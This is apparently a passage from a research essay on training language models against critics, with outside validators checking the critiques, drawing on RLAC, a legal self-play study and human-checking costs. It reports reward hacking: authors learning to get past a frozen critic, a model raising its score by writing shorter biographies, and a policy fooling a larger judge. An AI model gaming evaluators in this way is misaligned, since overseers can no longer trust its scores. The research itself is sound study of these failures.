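Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than having no critic, which seems to conflict with Gould and colleagues' result. This may be because selection only picks from solutions the author already writes, while over a long training run an author can learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes.

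An example published by Gould and colleagues shows why a judge needs to check critiques. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a line, the formula gives 6. The critic correctly said that the program was wrong, but its counterexample put the right number at 4 instead of 5. The judge's estimated chance that the program was correct fell to zero. The right number is 5 because it takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other.

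### Checking the criticism

One way to stop a critic from winning by persuasion is to check its criticism against something other than a language model's opinion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained an author to write short biographies and a critic to name the one claim most likely to be false. An outside *validator* first confirms that the biography makes the claim, since the critic could otherwise win by inventing one, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the author 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. DeepSeek's meta-verification also checks reported faults, but with a language model.

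The method saves work because a biography has no errors exactly when its most doubtful claim is true. If 3 of 30 claims are false, checking one at random finds an error 10% of the time, while a good critic could find a false one nearly every time.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with FactScore, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. Training with the critic raised the score for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 0.653 to 0.889. Training that checked every claim reached 0.867 and used 438,949 checks, 5.7 times the 76,800 used by the critic's method. However, FactScore supplied both the training checks and the final scores, so any false claims it accepted would count as improvements in both.

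The method also worked on code, where the critic proposes an input and the validator runs the program on it. Average scores on standard benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a full set of tests. The gain is small, but the method used about 2% as many test runs as training on the full set, and the benchmarks were separate from the validator.

The validator has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below its starting score of 0.619. The critic also has to keep learning. On code, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

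On biographies, the author model had a slightly higher FactScore with the frozen critic than with the trained one (0.825 against 0.817), but it achieved this by writing less, and FactScore doesn't penalise leaving out important facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average with the frozen critic and 21.6 with the trained one.

### What could check a criticism of a proposal?

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, tried a validator on legal argument, which is closer to a judgment-heavy task. In training, a model drafted an argument, an opponent attacked it, and a program checked the citations on both sides. A judge model then blindly compared arguments from this version with arguments from a version trained similarly but without an opponent. The version with an opponent won 28 times, lost 29 and tied 9. A follow-up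 with a stronger opponent ended 32 to 32.

With only 57 decisive comparisons, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The reward failed because it measured how well the arguments' citations matched a reference list, while a strong opponent cites different cases that support the other side. The attack therefore had almost no effect on the score, which in effect measured only whether the arguments cited the expected cases. The program could confirm that a citation was real, but it couldn't determine which side had the better argument.

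Some criticisms of essays and proposals are factual enough for a validator to check. A literature search can show that someone has already run an experiment, a calculation can show that a sample is too small, and a reader can check whether a source supports the claim attributed to it. These checks might resolve many of the disagreements in TASTE that came from misreading or not knowing earlier work, but not those about how much weight to give importance or novelty.

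The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that critique based on outside tools works only when something can verify the result, and that models that share biases tend to reach a redundant consensus when they debate. Using a second language model as the validator therefore brings back some of the original problem. Elasky and colleagues hope debate can break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably, but they haven't tested it on open-ended work.

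People could act as validators, but only for a sample of the criticisms. At two minutes each, the 76,800 checks in the biography experiment would take 2,560 hours. Checking a thousand would take about 33 hours, which might be enough to notice that a critic had started winning with false objections.

The judge would still have to decide how much a validated criticism matters. One real error invalidates a proof, but a proposal can have a confirmed weakness and still be the best one available. If the policy lost its whole reward for any confirmed fault, it would probably learn to write cautious proposals that leave little to criticize, much as the biographies became shorter.

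For open-ended tasks, the DeepMind team suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would be inexpensive, but Liu and colleagues' policy fooled a much larger judge it had never trained against. A blind expert comparison of proposals from policies trained with and without a critic would be more convincing.
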